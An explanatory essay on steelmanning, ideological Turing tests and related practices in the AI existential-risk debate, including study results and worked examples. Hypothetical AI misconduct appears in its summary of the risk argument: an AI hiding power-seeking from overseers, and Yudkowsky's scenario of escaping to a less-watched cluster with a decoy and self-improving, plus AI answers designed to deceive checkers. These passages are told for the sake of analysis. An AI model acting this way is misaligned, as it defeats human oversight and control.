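# Steelmanning, ideological Turing tests and adversarial collaboration in the AI risk debate

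## How the AI risk debate goes wrong, and what would count as a repair

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned give such a catastrophe a substantial probability this century, while the skeptics give it a very low one, though many of them still call the risk too high. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement warning of extinction, and the prominent AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton was among those who signed it. Within weeks the UN Secretary-General cited it as the judgment of scientists and experts, but Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts were deeply divided.

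In the AI risk debate, people in each camp often rebut claims that the other camp does not make. Several practices are meant to fix this. Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument one can build, even if no opponent has put it that way. An ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that judges cannot tell them from a person who holds it. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on a test or question and publish the result together. Other attempts include summaries that one side writes for readers who reject its case, joint statements, and conversations between the camps.

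### The core argument

People concerned about AI risk make their central argument in many forms. The version below draws on Lex Fridman Podcast interviews with two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Truong, Puranam and Koçak broke those interviews into separate premises in *Why They Disagree* (2025).

1. Developers may build AI systems that far exceed human abilities in planning, research and persuasion.
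2. Nobody writes the goals of such a system line by line. They emerge from training that developers understand poorly, so the system may pursue something nobody intended.
3. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system with unintended goals would therefore have reason to gain power, and to conceal this from people who could stop it.
4. A sufficiently capable system could succeed, because security has weak points in both software and people. Beyond its developers' control, it could improve itself unobserved.
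5. A single failure of this kind could be irreversible.

The argument doesn't require malice or an inborn wish to dominate, since the AI would seek power only as a means. Skeptics can dispute any of the steps. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and a leading skeptic, told Fridman that intelligence does not bring a drive for control, that designers can control how AI behaves, and that progress will be gradual enough for safeguards to improve, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy calls control of superintelligence fundamentally impossible, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Refuting that claim does not answer someone who says only that control may fail.

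### Misstating the other view

In October 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders sorted the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the doomsayers envision AI as a "godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity capable of controlling everything". This description includes the AI's great power but leaves out why anyone expects AI systems to acquire goals that their makers did not want, or why those goals would lead to a bid for power. The essay does mention the paper clip maximizer, a hypothetical machine that consumes the Earth's resources for the sake of one goal, but it appears in a list of monsters and its goal is programmed, whereas the core argument concerns goals that nobody programmed. Schneier and Sanders also report a real objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who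 expects the dangers to come slowly enough for people to change course.

People worried about extinction from AI weaken their opponents' arguments too. Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that by this logic "everything distracts from everything", so climate change would distract from obesity, and obesity from the January 6th attack. This reply treats the critics' argument as a claim about all problems. Schneier and Sanders make a narrower claim, that a powerful technology elite amplifies the extinction story and that the story could smother the momentum for rules on present harms. They even share the reply's premise that "there is more than one problem in the world", since they call civilization "big enough to tackle more than one problem at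 a time". One commenter on the post objected that choosing which problem to work on matters a great deal, because work on one can take something away from another.

Some participants skip the argument and explain the other side's views by its motives. Fisher and Severini collect examples. The investor Marc Andreessen divides the pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", and the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to a political ideology. Hinton attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Any of these explanations might be true, but all five steps of the core argument would still need an answer.

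### Answering a different question

Two people can describe each other's views fairly and still not be disagreeing, because they are answering different questions. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's economic impact to the next ten years and doubted that anyone could usefully forecast further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expected human-level machine intelligence by about mid-century. AI could have a modest effect over one decade and cause a catastrophe in a later one, so the two forecasts could both be right.

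People in the debate also have different outcomes in mind. Yampolskiy counts extinction, extreme suffering and the loss of human purpose among the risks, along with a future in which people survive but hold no power. The reformers whom Schneier and Sanders describe worry about racist policing, biased hiring and traumatic, badly paid work for AI contractors. "AI will be a disaster" can therefore be true by one of these lists and false by the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with skeptics and concerned experts found that the size of the gap between them depends on the time horizon and the definition of the outcome.

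The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) causes similar trouble. Fisher and Severini use it for AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, but say they have no very precise definition in mind. LeCun expects many capabilities to improve gradually, with no single event at which AGI emerges, so a warning about the day AGI arrives describes something he doesn't think will happen.

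### Having no shared test

Even when two people address the same claim, they may not agree on what would count as evidence. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk have no testable content and contradict themselves. Yudkowsky described a sequence in which a system learns enough about its surroundings to find security flaws, reaches the internet, copies itself to a less closely watched computing cluster, leaving a decoy behind, and improves itself on the new cluster. Truong and colleagues traced this clash to two separate disagreements, one over whether such arguments are testable and the other over whether the escape story is coherent. Adding detail to the story is unlikely to persuade Andreessen if he rejects such stories as evidence. The final stage would be useless as a test because it would come too late. Experiments can test earlier stages, such as whether a system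 can find and exploit a security flaw, but they settle something between the two men only if both accept beforehand that the results bear on the conclusion.

A longer-running dispute over technological progress shows that this problem can persist even when both sides value data. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technology as a whole grows exponentially. The forecaster Theodore Modis holds that growth follows S-curves, which climb steeply and then level off. The standard S-curve, K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), has a ceiling K, a growth rate r and a midpoint t₀. Long before the midpoint it is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)), so early data cannot be used to tell the two apart. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil told Modis they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Later data did test a narrower claim. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption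 and projected a ceiling of about 72%, but use in the United States has since reached about 92%. This is evidence against his curve, but hardly against S-curves in general.

### Two attempts to diagnose the dispute

Truong and colleagues tried to find exactly where the two sides' arguments diverge. The December 2025 version of their study, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, covers 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast up to April 2025. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarized what each guest said about AI and divided it into conclusions and premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared and merged their results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a moral judgment. They also added unstated premises that a guest's conclusion needed.

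This produced 82 arguments about existential risk, of which 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. In each of those 1,072 pairs, the models then looked for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict that does not depend on another conflict. The table compares the results with a baseline, the share expected if each type of premise were the root in proportion to how common it is.

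| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Current fact | 19% | 38% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

Causal claims are therefore the largest source of the split, but not a majority of it. Definitions are the most overrepresented relative to their baseline, which fits the suspicion that many opponents are answering different questions. When the researchers grouped the causal conflicts by theme, they found throughout that some guests see AI as an artifact that engineers can design and correct, while others see it as a process that produces properties no designer can foresee. The researchers think experiments could address a few of the resulting questions, such as the effect of regulation, but expect evidence to do little to resolve others, including whether danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes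 from human misuse.

The percentages are best treated as rough, for several reasons. The premises are language models' paraphrases, not quotations, and about 96% of the arguments in the full collection contain at least one premise that the speaker never stated. All three models agreed at least 75% of the time on every task, which suggests they were consistent but doesn't show they were accurate. The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 arguments, so one unusual argument affects dozens of pairs. Some labels are also debatable. The models classed the root of the LeCun–Yampolskiy disagreement, whether anyone can control advanced AI, as a matter of current fact, although it concerns machines that did not yet exist. The paper also sorts 518 causal divergences, although 37% of 1,072 is only about 395. A later, larger version allows a pair to have several roots, which seems more realistic.

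The near absence of moral conflict needs especially careful interpretation because speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated. The models supplied these premises, for example that the destruction of humanity is bad, which nobody on either side would dispute. People may still differ over how much present benefit to give up for a small reduction in risk, and this method could easily miss that disagreement. The researchers also acknowledge that the guests are not a representative sample. About 88% are men, and academics and technology executives make up over 60% of those who discussed AI risk.

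Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, ask an earlier question, why people disagree about whether AI will transform society at all, and leave aside whether AGI would be good or bad. Their strong "transformationalists" are certain that it will, and the weak ones think it probable. Their "skeptics" doubt it. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics reject such forecasting. Doubting transformation is different from doubting existential catastrophe, since a person can expect AI to transform everything and still think extinction very unlikely.

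Fisher and Severini say that three questions divide the two groups. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognize it. The second is how long a period a technological prediction can sensibly cover. The third is whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks on progress, keep level with them or fall behind, which would lead respectively to accelerating growth, steady growth or stagnation. They say none of the answers can be scientifically proven. This seems right for parts of the first question but too strong for the third, where they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Their method is an interpretive reading of selected authors, from the historian Henry Adams to Acemoglu, with no sample and no count, so it cannot show how common any of these positions is. Their account also bears mainly on the first step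 of the core argument, that AI will be transformative. Someone who accepts that step still has to decide about goals, power and control.

### Four results a remedy might produce

A practice meant to improve this debate could help participants state the other side's view correctly, find where they disagree, change their beliefs or agree on what to do. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next.

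LeCun's argument, as the models reconstructed it, has 12 premises, and Yampolskiy's has 31. Each man could learn to recite the other's premises perfectly and still not know which of the 43 causes their disagreement. Finding that premise takes further work and may change nobody's mind. Knowing that the dispute depends on whether designers can control AI is not evidence that they can. This knowledge may even harden opinion. Truong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and co-authors in which people became less open to an opponent's arguments after learning that the opponent thought differently from them. Some organizers do not aim to change minds. In Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), the hosts looked for common ground between the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, but said that they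 were not trying to force agreement.

Beliefs can also change without becoming more accurate. If concerned people lower their estimates of the risk and skeptics raise theirs, the gap narrows, but both groups may end up further from the truth than one of them was at the start.

People who share beliefs about AI can still disagree about policy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that automation will eliminate jobs, but Dalio wanted an emergency plan and Altman saw no cause for alarm. Yampolskiy thinks a global pause in AI development is necessary but infeasible, so someone who accepted his whole view of the danger would still not know what to do about it. People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about risk. A law requiring AI companies to disclose more about how they develop their systems could win the votes of people who fear extinction and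 people who fear biased hiring software, without either group changing its mind about the other's fear.

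## Steelmanning: answering a stronger argument than the one given

Steelmanning means answering the best case for an opposing view, whoever thought of it. The name plays on the straw man, a version of an opponent's argument made weak so that it is easy to refute. Rob Bensinger argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that steelmanning should not be a standard part of most arguments. ("ITT" stands for ideological Turing test.) Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

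"Steelmanning" can mean several things. A critic may keep the opponent's conclusion and supply a better argument for it, or may replace the conclusion with a nearby one that seems more sensible. If an author writes that AI will certainly kill everyone, one critic might look for better grounds for certainty, while another might respond to the milder claim that AI could kill everyone. Commenters on JP Addison's *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), which defends the practice, mention other uses, such as repairing each flaw in a bad argument to show that it still fails, or looking for the assumptions that would make a conclusion valid.

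### Charity and Rapoport's rules

People often confuse steelmanning with the principle of charity, which philosophers developed as a rule for interpreting what someone says. Neil Wilson named the principle in the late 1950s. He proposed that if Charles makes five statements about "Caesar", we should take the name to refer to whoever makes the most of them true. In its wider use, the principle is to prefer a rational reading of someone's words when the words allow one. In both uses the listener is trying to find out what the speaker meant, whereas a steelmanner may depart from it. Charity can mislead, because people sometimes hold false or confused beliefs. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity", under which listeners attribute to the speaker the beliefs they themselves would have had in the speaker's circumstances. This leaves room for the speaker to be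 wrong for understandable reasons.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a stricter procedure, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian (2014) reprints it from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps*. In paraphrase, a critic should:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way themselves.
2. List any points of agreement, especially those that few other people share.
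3. Mention anything they have learned from the other person.
4. Only then rebut or criticize.

In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, Dennett argues that attacking caricatures is easy but wastes everyone's time, because they usually have nothing to do with the real issue. In *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, he admits that a critic can't always satisfy the first rule, but thinks it is worth trying.

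Rapoport's first rule resembles steelmanning, since the critic may end up putting the view better than its holder did. In steelmanning only the critic judges the result, but under Rapoport's rule the holder does, so a critic who has slipped in a different argument is likely to find out.

Getting that approval takes work, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that scientists and philosophers almost never follow Rapoport's first rule and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. He values the rule as a reader because he often has to form a quick impression of an unfamiliar debate. Many people who follow the AI risk debate are in the same position, because they read one side's account of the other and never check it against the original.

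### Bensinger's case against steelmanning as a habit

Bensinger collected remarks that he and others had made over several years. Put in order, his argument runs as follows.

1. What another person believes is a question of fact, so the answer should be accurate, whether or not it makes the person look reasonable.
2. A critic who steelmans a mistaken belief replaces it with a different one that the critic finds more plausible.
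3. This makes the original mistake harder to notice and correct. It also makes it harder to understand what people really believe and why they act as they do.
4. Inventing better arguments is useful for brainstorming, but it changes the topic, and the critic should say so openly.
5. Most arguments should therefore be about learning the truth of the matter, describing each other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, and finding cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Steelmanning is "a useful niche skill" outside that core.

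The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is plainly true when the critic changes the conclusion. When the critic keeps the conclusion and improves the argument, the opponent's reasons are replaced with new ones that the opponent may not care about. Critics also tend to choose improvements that suit their own assumptions. A LessWrong user illustrated this with an ancient Roman who opposes welfare spending and reads a progressive's article in favour of it. The article seems foolish to him until he reinterprets it as a claim that welfare would please Annona, the goddess of the grain supply. He now takes the proposal more seriously, but he understands its author no better.

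Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky, commenting on the blogger Ozy Brennan's 2016 essay *Against Steelmanning*, said that steelmanning makes sense for someone who has met an idea only in a garbled media report and wonders what an intelligent believer might think. He added that steelmanning someone who is present usually implies that they are as confused as the media.

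Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. A critic can say "on my assumptions, the plausible thing that sounds most like this is...", which tells the other person what those assumptions are. A critic can also grant a conclusion for a different reason, but must be prepared to hear that the original reason matters later. In the AI risk debate, for example, a skeptic might grant that AI could cause a catastrophe because terrorists could use it. This concession gains a concerned opponent little, because the core argument is about systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and keeping AI away from terrorists would not stop such a system.

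Bensinger is harsher on charity than on steelmanning. He says the word blurs two norms, being friendly to people and having accurate beliefs about them, and lets anyone whose claim sounds absurd call the critic uncharitable without explaining what they did mean. He still wants people to guard against an unfairly negative view of their opponents. In 2019 he conceded that the vagueness might help people abandon a false view without embarrassment, by claiming they had meant the better version, but he later decided that charity was simply a bad norm.

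Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the 2023 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. A commenter on Addison's post understood him to reject steelmanning because he wants people to understand what he is saying rather than interpret him charitably.

A LessWrong thread with the same title as that interview contains an example of the difference. Yudkowsky had argued that AI systems could not be trusted to help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, because they learn to produce whatever wins human approval, which may not be the truth. One listener thought this contradicted two of his other views, that people could solve alignment themselves and that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If both were true, people should be able to check an AI's answers. The listener suggested a "charitable interpretation",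 that AI help is "not going to be as usable as you think", which removes the contradiction by weakening the claim. Another participant replied that human researchers presumably do not have to worry about deceiving one another, whereas an AI's proposals might be designed to mislead whoever checks them. This reply does not weaken Yudkowsky's claim, and it explains why he might hold it alongside the other two. It could still be wrong, since some answers are easy to check even if their source is deceptive, but that objection would at least address his argument.

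### Why others defend it

Zack Davis reversed Bensinger's title in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Passing an ideological Turing test shows that someone has a good model of another person's beliefs, but Davis usually wants a good model of the world. He says he could not pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and that this seems basically fine because he has limited time and already has strong reasons to think the belief is false. He also does not want critics to have to prove that they understand him before they speak, since someone who could not state his view well may still have noticed a flaw in it.

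Davis says steelmanning comes naturally to anyone who wants to learn. If a criticism of his view is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns nothing by rebutting only the faulty version. He compares this with programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggested change to their code after altering it, and nobody feels misrepresented.

This answers Bensinger well if the question is whether a conclusion is true. Refuting one argument for a conclusion is little reason to reject it if a better argument exists, whoever thought of it. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, and it learns little about that from a podcast guest's bad argument for either side.

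Davis admits that some people who believe they are improving an argument make it worse, and he would have them check that they understand it. He treats this as an exception, but it may be common. A commenter on his post described how it happens. Someone holds a view for five reasons, but leaves out one because it seems obvious and two because they are complicated or forgotten, then explains the remaining two imperfectly. The listener tries to improve two half-understood reasons without knowing about the other three. This danger exists in the AI risk debate, since Truong and colleagues' models judged that nearly every argument in the podcast interviews needed at least one premise the speaker had not stated.

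Addison points out that defining a steelman as the strongest version of a view leaves open who decides which version is strongest. He answers that the steelmanner does, because the purpose is to improve the steelmanner's own beliefs. For example, a friend who loves dogs might tell an unhappy person who doesn't much like them to get one. The friend talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't persuade the listener, but also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. The listener focuses on this remark and realizes that a cat might help. The friend never suggested a cat, and a perfect restatement of the friend's case might not have led to the idea.

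Addison accepts much of what Bensinger asks for. He advises people to focus on understanding during a conversation and to steelman privately afterwards. He says anyone who shares a steelman should label it as their own version, which he likens to fan fiction. Chana Messinger, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, liked the comparison because it undercuts the condescending suggestion that the steelmanner can state people's views better than those people can. Another commenter wondered why anyone should invent a stronger argument when they could look one up. On AI risk, looking one up is often better, because both sides have published far more careful arguments than those on podcasts and social media.

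Skeptics may need the help more, however. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that people are more likely to keep reading about AI risk if the first arguments they meet seem true to them. If so, the people who know the arguments best will mostly be those who were inclined to believe them, and a thoughtful skeptic's objection may look weak only because the skeptic has not read the existing replies. Readers worried about AI risk might then learn something by repairing the objection. An alternative the same commenter mentioned is to pay reasonable skeptics to study the arguments in depth, which would let them decide how to revise their own objections.

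Steelmanning can also reveal agreement. Another participant recalled arguing about free will for over an hour with a religious opponent, who finally explained that the participant's central point had to be right in some sense, because God has perfect knowledge of the future. The opponent had been objecting mainly to its wording. If the opponent had translated the point into religious terms earlier, they could have spent the hour on their real differences. The translation worked, though, because the person who had made the point was there to recognize it.

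Bensinger is mostly asking how to find out what a person thinks, while the defenders are mostly asking how to find out what is true. For someone privately deciding how much to worry about AI, the defenders have the better case. But steelmanning is a poor way to stop people talking past each other, because a critic who answers an argument nobody has made is also talking past the other person. It can still help in a conversation if the critic first restates the other person's actual view, has them confirm the restatement, and then offers the steelman as a separate argument.

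### Two sentences from the AI risk debate

In 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope published a long reply to an interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. One of Yudkowsky's examples was ice cream, which people love although it did not exist while they were evolving. He suggested that AI systems might likewise come to want things their training was never meant to make them want. Pope replied that people come to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding. His lesson for developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

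A faithful restatement would be that an AI system becomes inclined to do what training rewards it for doing, and that if developers do not reward bad actions, the system will not acquire a taste for them in the way people acquire a taste for ice cream.

The obvious worry is that developers will reward some bad actions by mistake because they cannot always recognize them. A sympathetic critic might repair the argument by conceding that this will sometimes happen, but arguing that it does little harm as long as the mistakes are rare and follow no pattern the system could learn.

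The worry doesn't defeat the steelman, but the steelman rests on a different premise from Pope's advice. His advice works only if developers can avoid rewarding bad actions, whereas the steelman requires that occasional mistakes be harmless, so different evidence bears on each. An experiment in which a handful of wrongly rewarded actions ruined a system's behaviour would refute the steelman but not Pope's advice, which it would make more urgent. Pope may well accept the steelman too, but only he can confirm that. One reader responded to Pope's sentence, in a comment on his post *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by asking what would happen if someone deliberately rewarded an AI for bad actions. This question concerns misuse rather than accidents, and the reader acknowledged that it might be outside the post's scope.

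Yudkowsky's sentence comes from the Fridman interview, in which Fridman had suggested that there is something deeply human in the text AI systems learn from. As a listener quoted him in the LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky answered that training a system to predict such text does not mean that "the mind picked out by gradient descent... is itself a human". Gradient descent adjusts a system in small steps to reduce its errors.

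A faithful restatement of his claim would be, "Training selects a system for how well it predicts what people write. A system could do this well without having human motives, just as an actor can play a character without sharing the character's feelings. Humanlike output therefore does not show that the system has a humanlike mind." The claim is modest, since he argues only that human motives do not follow from the training and leaves open what other motives the system might have.

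A critic who finds talk of alien minds far-fetched might construct a more down-to-earth argument: "Suppose the system turns out to be humanlike. People with unchecked power have often abused it, so a humanlike system far more capable than any person would also be dangerous."

Many readers will find the steelman more convincing because history supports it. But it relies on human motives being dangerous when joined to great power, whereas Yudkowsky's premise was that the system's motives may not be human. In the same thread, a skeptical listener replied to Yudkowsky that an AI raised on human data would be "extra human, not alien at all". If so, the worry about alien motives goes away, but the steelman becomes more relevant. The listener answered the steelman too, saying that even an army of sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would regard people as their own kind and would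 not try to kill everyone. This is a separate claim about how powerful humanlike minds behave, and it needs its own evidence. Fear of alien motives is a reason to develop ways of inspecting what happens inside an AI system, while fear of abused power is a reason to limit what any system may control, however human it seems.

### What is known about its effects

No study appears to have measured what steelmanning does to a dispute, on AI risk or any other subject. The evidence is personal testimony. Karnofsky describes how it feels when other people rewrite his views, while Addison and Davis describe what they learn by rewriting other people's, so all three could be right. One participant in the discussion of Davis's post was unimpressed by the critics and said that a long list of steelmen going wrong, with examples of ideological Turing tests working efficiently instead, might change their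 mind. Even such a list would not show how often steelmen go wrong. An experiment could show this by randomly assigning people to either restate or steelman an opponent's argument before replying. The opponents would then rate how accurately the replies described their views, and independent judges who did not know the assignments would check whether each pair had found the premise they disagreed on.

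## The ideological Turing test: stating a view so that its holders accept it

Under Rapoport's first rule, a critic must restate a view in terms its holder approves. In an ideological Turing test, the critic tries to pass as a holder of the view among people who really hold it. Bensinger values the ability to pass this test more than steelmanning.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in June 2011 in a blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*, now on Bet On It. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan was answering the economist Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan doubted this and proposed a way to test it. He would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where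 liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet that he would fool more voters. Voters guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so a much larger share of votes for the impostor would mean that they could detect a difference.

Caplan also thought such tests could provide evidence about who is right. He argued that a position is more likely to be correct if almost everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, and less likely if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. He admitted that this criterion is imperfect, especially for "highly idiosyncratic views". It would be hard to apply to AI risk, because people who find the core argument plausible are probably more willing to study it, so agreement among those who can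 explain it well may only reflect who chose to learn it.

### Procedure and scoring

Most people who have tried the test used written texts, which are easier to organize than a chat room. A careful version has five steps.

1. The organizers put the same questions to people who hold a view and people who reject it.
2. The holders answer honestly, and the others answer as if they held the view.
3. The organizers remove the authors' names and mix the texts.
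4. Judges who hold the view mark each text as real or fake.
5. The organizers compare how often the judges accept the impostors' texts with how often they accept the real ones.

People have often skipped some of these steps. When Caplan (2011) invited readers to try the test, a commenter complained that everyone's judgment would be biased because the writers had signed their attempts. The Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* describes the judges as "outside observers", whereas Caplan wanted judges who held the view. An outsider may not know the view well enough to notice a mistake.

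Suppose ten skeptics explain why they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and ten concerned writers answer the same questions while posing as skeptics. Twenty other skeptics judge all twenty texts, which gives 200 verdicts on the real texts and 200 on the fakes. They accept the real texts 140 times, or 70%.

If the judges accept the impostors' texts 130 times out of 200, or 65%, they can barely tell real texts from fakes. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy is the average of the share of real texts they accept and the share of fakes they reject, which is (70% + 35%) / 2 = 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. If they accept the impostors' texts only 60 times, or 30%, their accuracy rises to 70%, so the impostors have got something wrong that skeptics recognize.

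| Case | Real texts accepted | Impostors' texts accepted | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good imitation | 70% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Poor imitation | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Good imitation, suspicious judges | 35% | 30% | 52.5% |

The baseline is the share of judges who accept the real writers, because judges who know that some texts are fake will also doubt genuine ones. An impostor who convinces 65% of the judges does almost as well as the genuine skeptics. In the last row, the judges are so suspicious that 30% is a good result.

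Ten texts per side is a small sample, however. If nine impostors matched the real writers at 70% and the tenth managed only 20%, the impostors' average would fall to 65%. A small test is also easier to pass, since impostors pass when the judges fail to find a difference.

A contest run by the blogger Ozy Brennan shows that readers can doubt a sincere statement of a view. Supporters and opponents of "social justice" politics each wrote one honest entry and one posing as the other side. One supporter, who described the outcome in Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, convinced 75% of readers that he was an opponent, and the winner convinced 85%. But among the supporters' honest entries, his tied for the one readers thought most likely to be fake. He suspected that he had written it too hastily and too briefly.

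### Approval and blind judging

Under Rapoport's rule, the person judging a summary of their view usually knows who wrote it. They may approve out of politeness, or object because they distrust the critic. Blind judging removes both problems. People may also approve a steelman of their view because its argument is better than anything they would have said. Blind judging makes this less likely if the judges look for impostors, because an unusually clever argument may stand out.

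Asking a view's holders to approve a summary has advantages over a blind test. A holder who dislikes the summary can explain what is wrong with it, and the critic can try again, whereas a verdict of "fake" comes without a correction. Approval also works when only one person holds the view, while a blind test needs enough holders to write the real texts and judge them.

### What experiments have found

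Psychologists ran a similar test long before Caplan named the ideological Turing test. On Econlib, he describes a 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons of students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War. The students wrote statements they thought a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse, and other students said whether they agreed with the statements written for their own side. Both hawks and doves rejected more of the statements written by their opponents than of those written by people on their own side.

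In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) also measured agreement, using British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) without knowing which side the writer was on.

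The researchers used two pass marks. A reason met the absolute mark if a holder of the view rated it 6 ("agree") or higher. It met the relative mark if its rating was at least the average for reasons given by real holders, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Impostors | Mean rating of real reasons | Mean rating of impostors' reasons | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
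| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

Holders preferred the real reasons in all six cases, but the gap was more than about a quarter of a point only in the vaccine dispute. By the absolute mark, non-vegans seem far better at posing as vegans than vegans are at posing as non-vegans. The difference disappears under the relative mark because non-vegans were lukewarm about reasons for not being vegan, whoever wrote them. The two pass rates for vaccine supporters posing as opponents look odd, because both marks should fall at 6 and the rates ought to match.

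The pass rates are hard to interpret alone because many sincere reasons also fall below an average. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the figures are surprisingly good or bad. Their raters also saw text that was easier to accept than what a judge looking for fakes would have seen, because the researchers deleted insults and put everything in the first person. For example, a jibe about "idiots" became "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". Because the raters said only whether they agreed, a writer could pass with an attractive reason that people who hold the view never give.

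People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents, but how much better depended on the pass mark. Under the absolute mark, 44% of those who failed and 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents in the veganism dispute were immoral. Under the relative mark, the figures were 56% and 58%. On Brexit, 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. The writers rated their opponents before they wrote anything, so these differences are not evidence that taking the test improved their attitudes. People who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did not pass more often.

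For Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a randomly assigned party, so about half had to lie. Writers who convinced most readers earned a bonus. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then each read 16 statements and judged which were fake.

The researchers scored the readers with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure equal to z(H) − z(F). H is the share of real texts that readers call real, F is the share of fakes they call real, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means readers cannot tell real texts from fakes. The judges in the invented example would score 0.14 if they accepted 65% of the fakes and 1.05 if they accepted 30%. The readers in this study scored about zero, even when judging statements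 for their own party. Strong partisans pretended as well as moderates did, and writers could not predict how convincing their own statements would be.

A statistical program could tell the fakes from the real statements about 70% of the time, so the two did differ, but human readers missed the difference. The task may also have been too easy for the impostors, because Americans hear about both parties constantly and a reader cannot question a 100-word statement. A study by Mike Yeomans, mentioned in Experimental History, found that people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. Most people know far less about AI risk than about the two parties, so impostors might also do worse on that topic.

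### Pretending can change the pretender

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, studied how the exercise affects participants. They randomly assigned 203 students to argue either their own side or the opposite one on divisive issues such as abortion law. In the first sessions, 151 students debated in an anonymous chat, and in later sessions, 52 only wrote statements. Other participants judged who had the better argument and who was pretending, and students earned more if they did well on both counts.

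Students who argued the opposite side moved toward it, or at least toward the middle. The shift was 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.61 after debating, though the paper's abstract gives 0.51 for debating. Two to six weeks later, the shifts were still 0.73 and 0.50.

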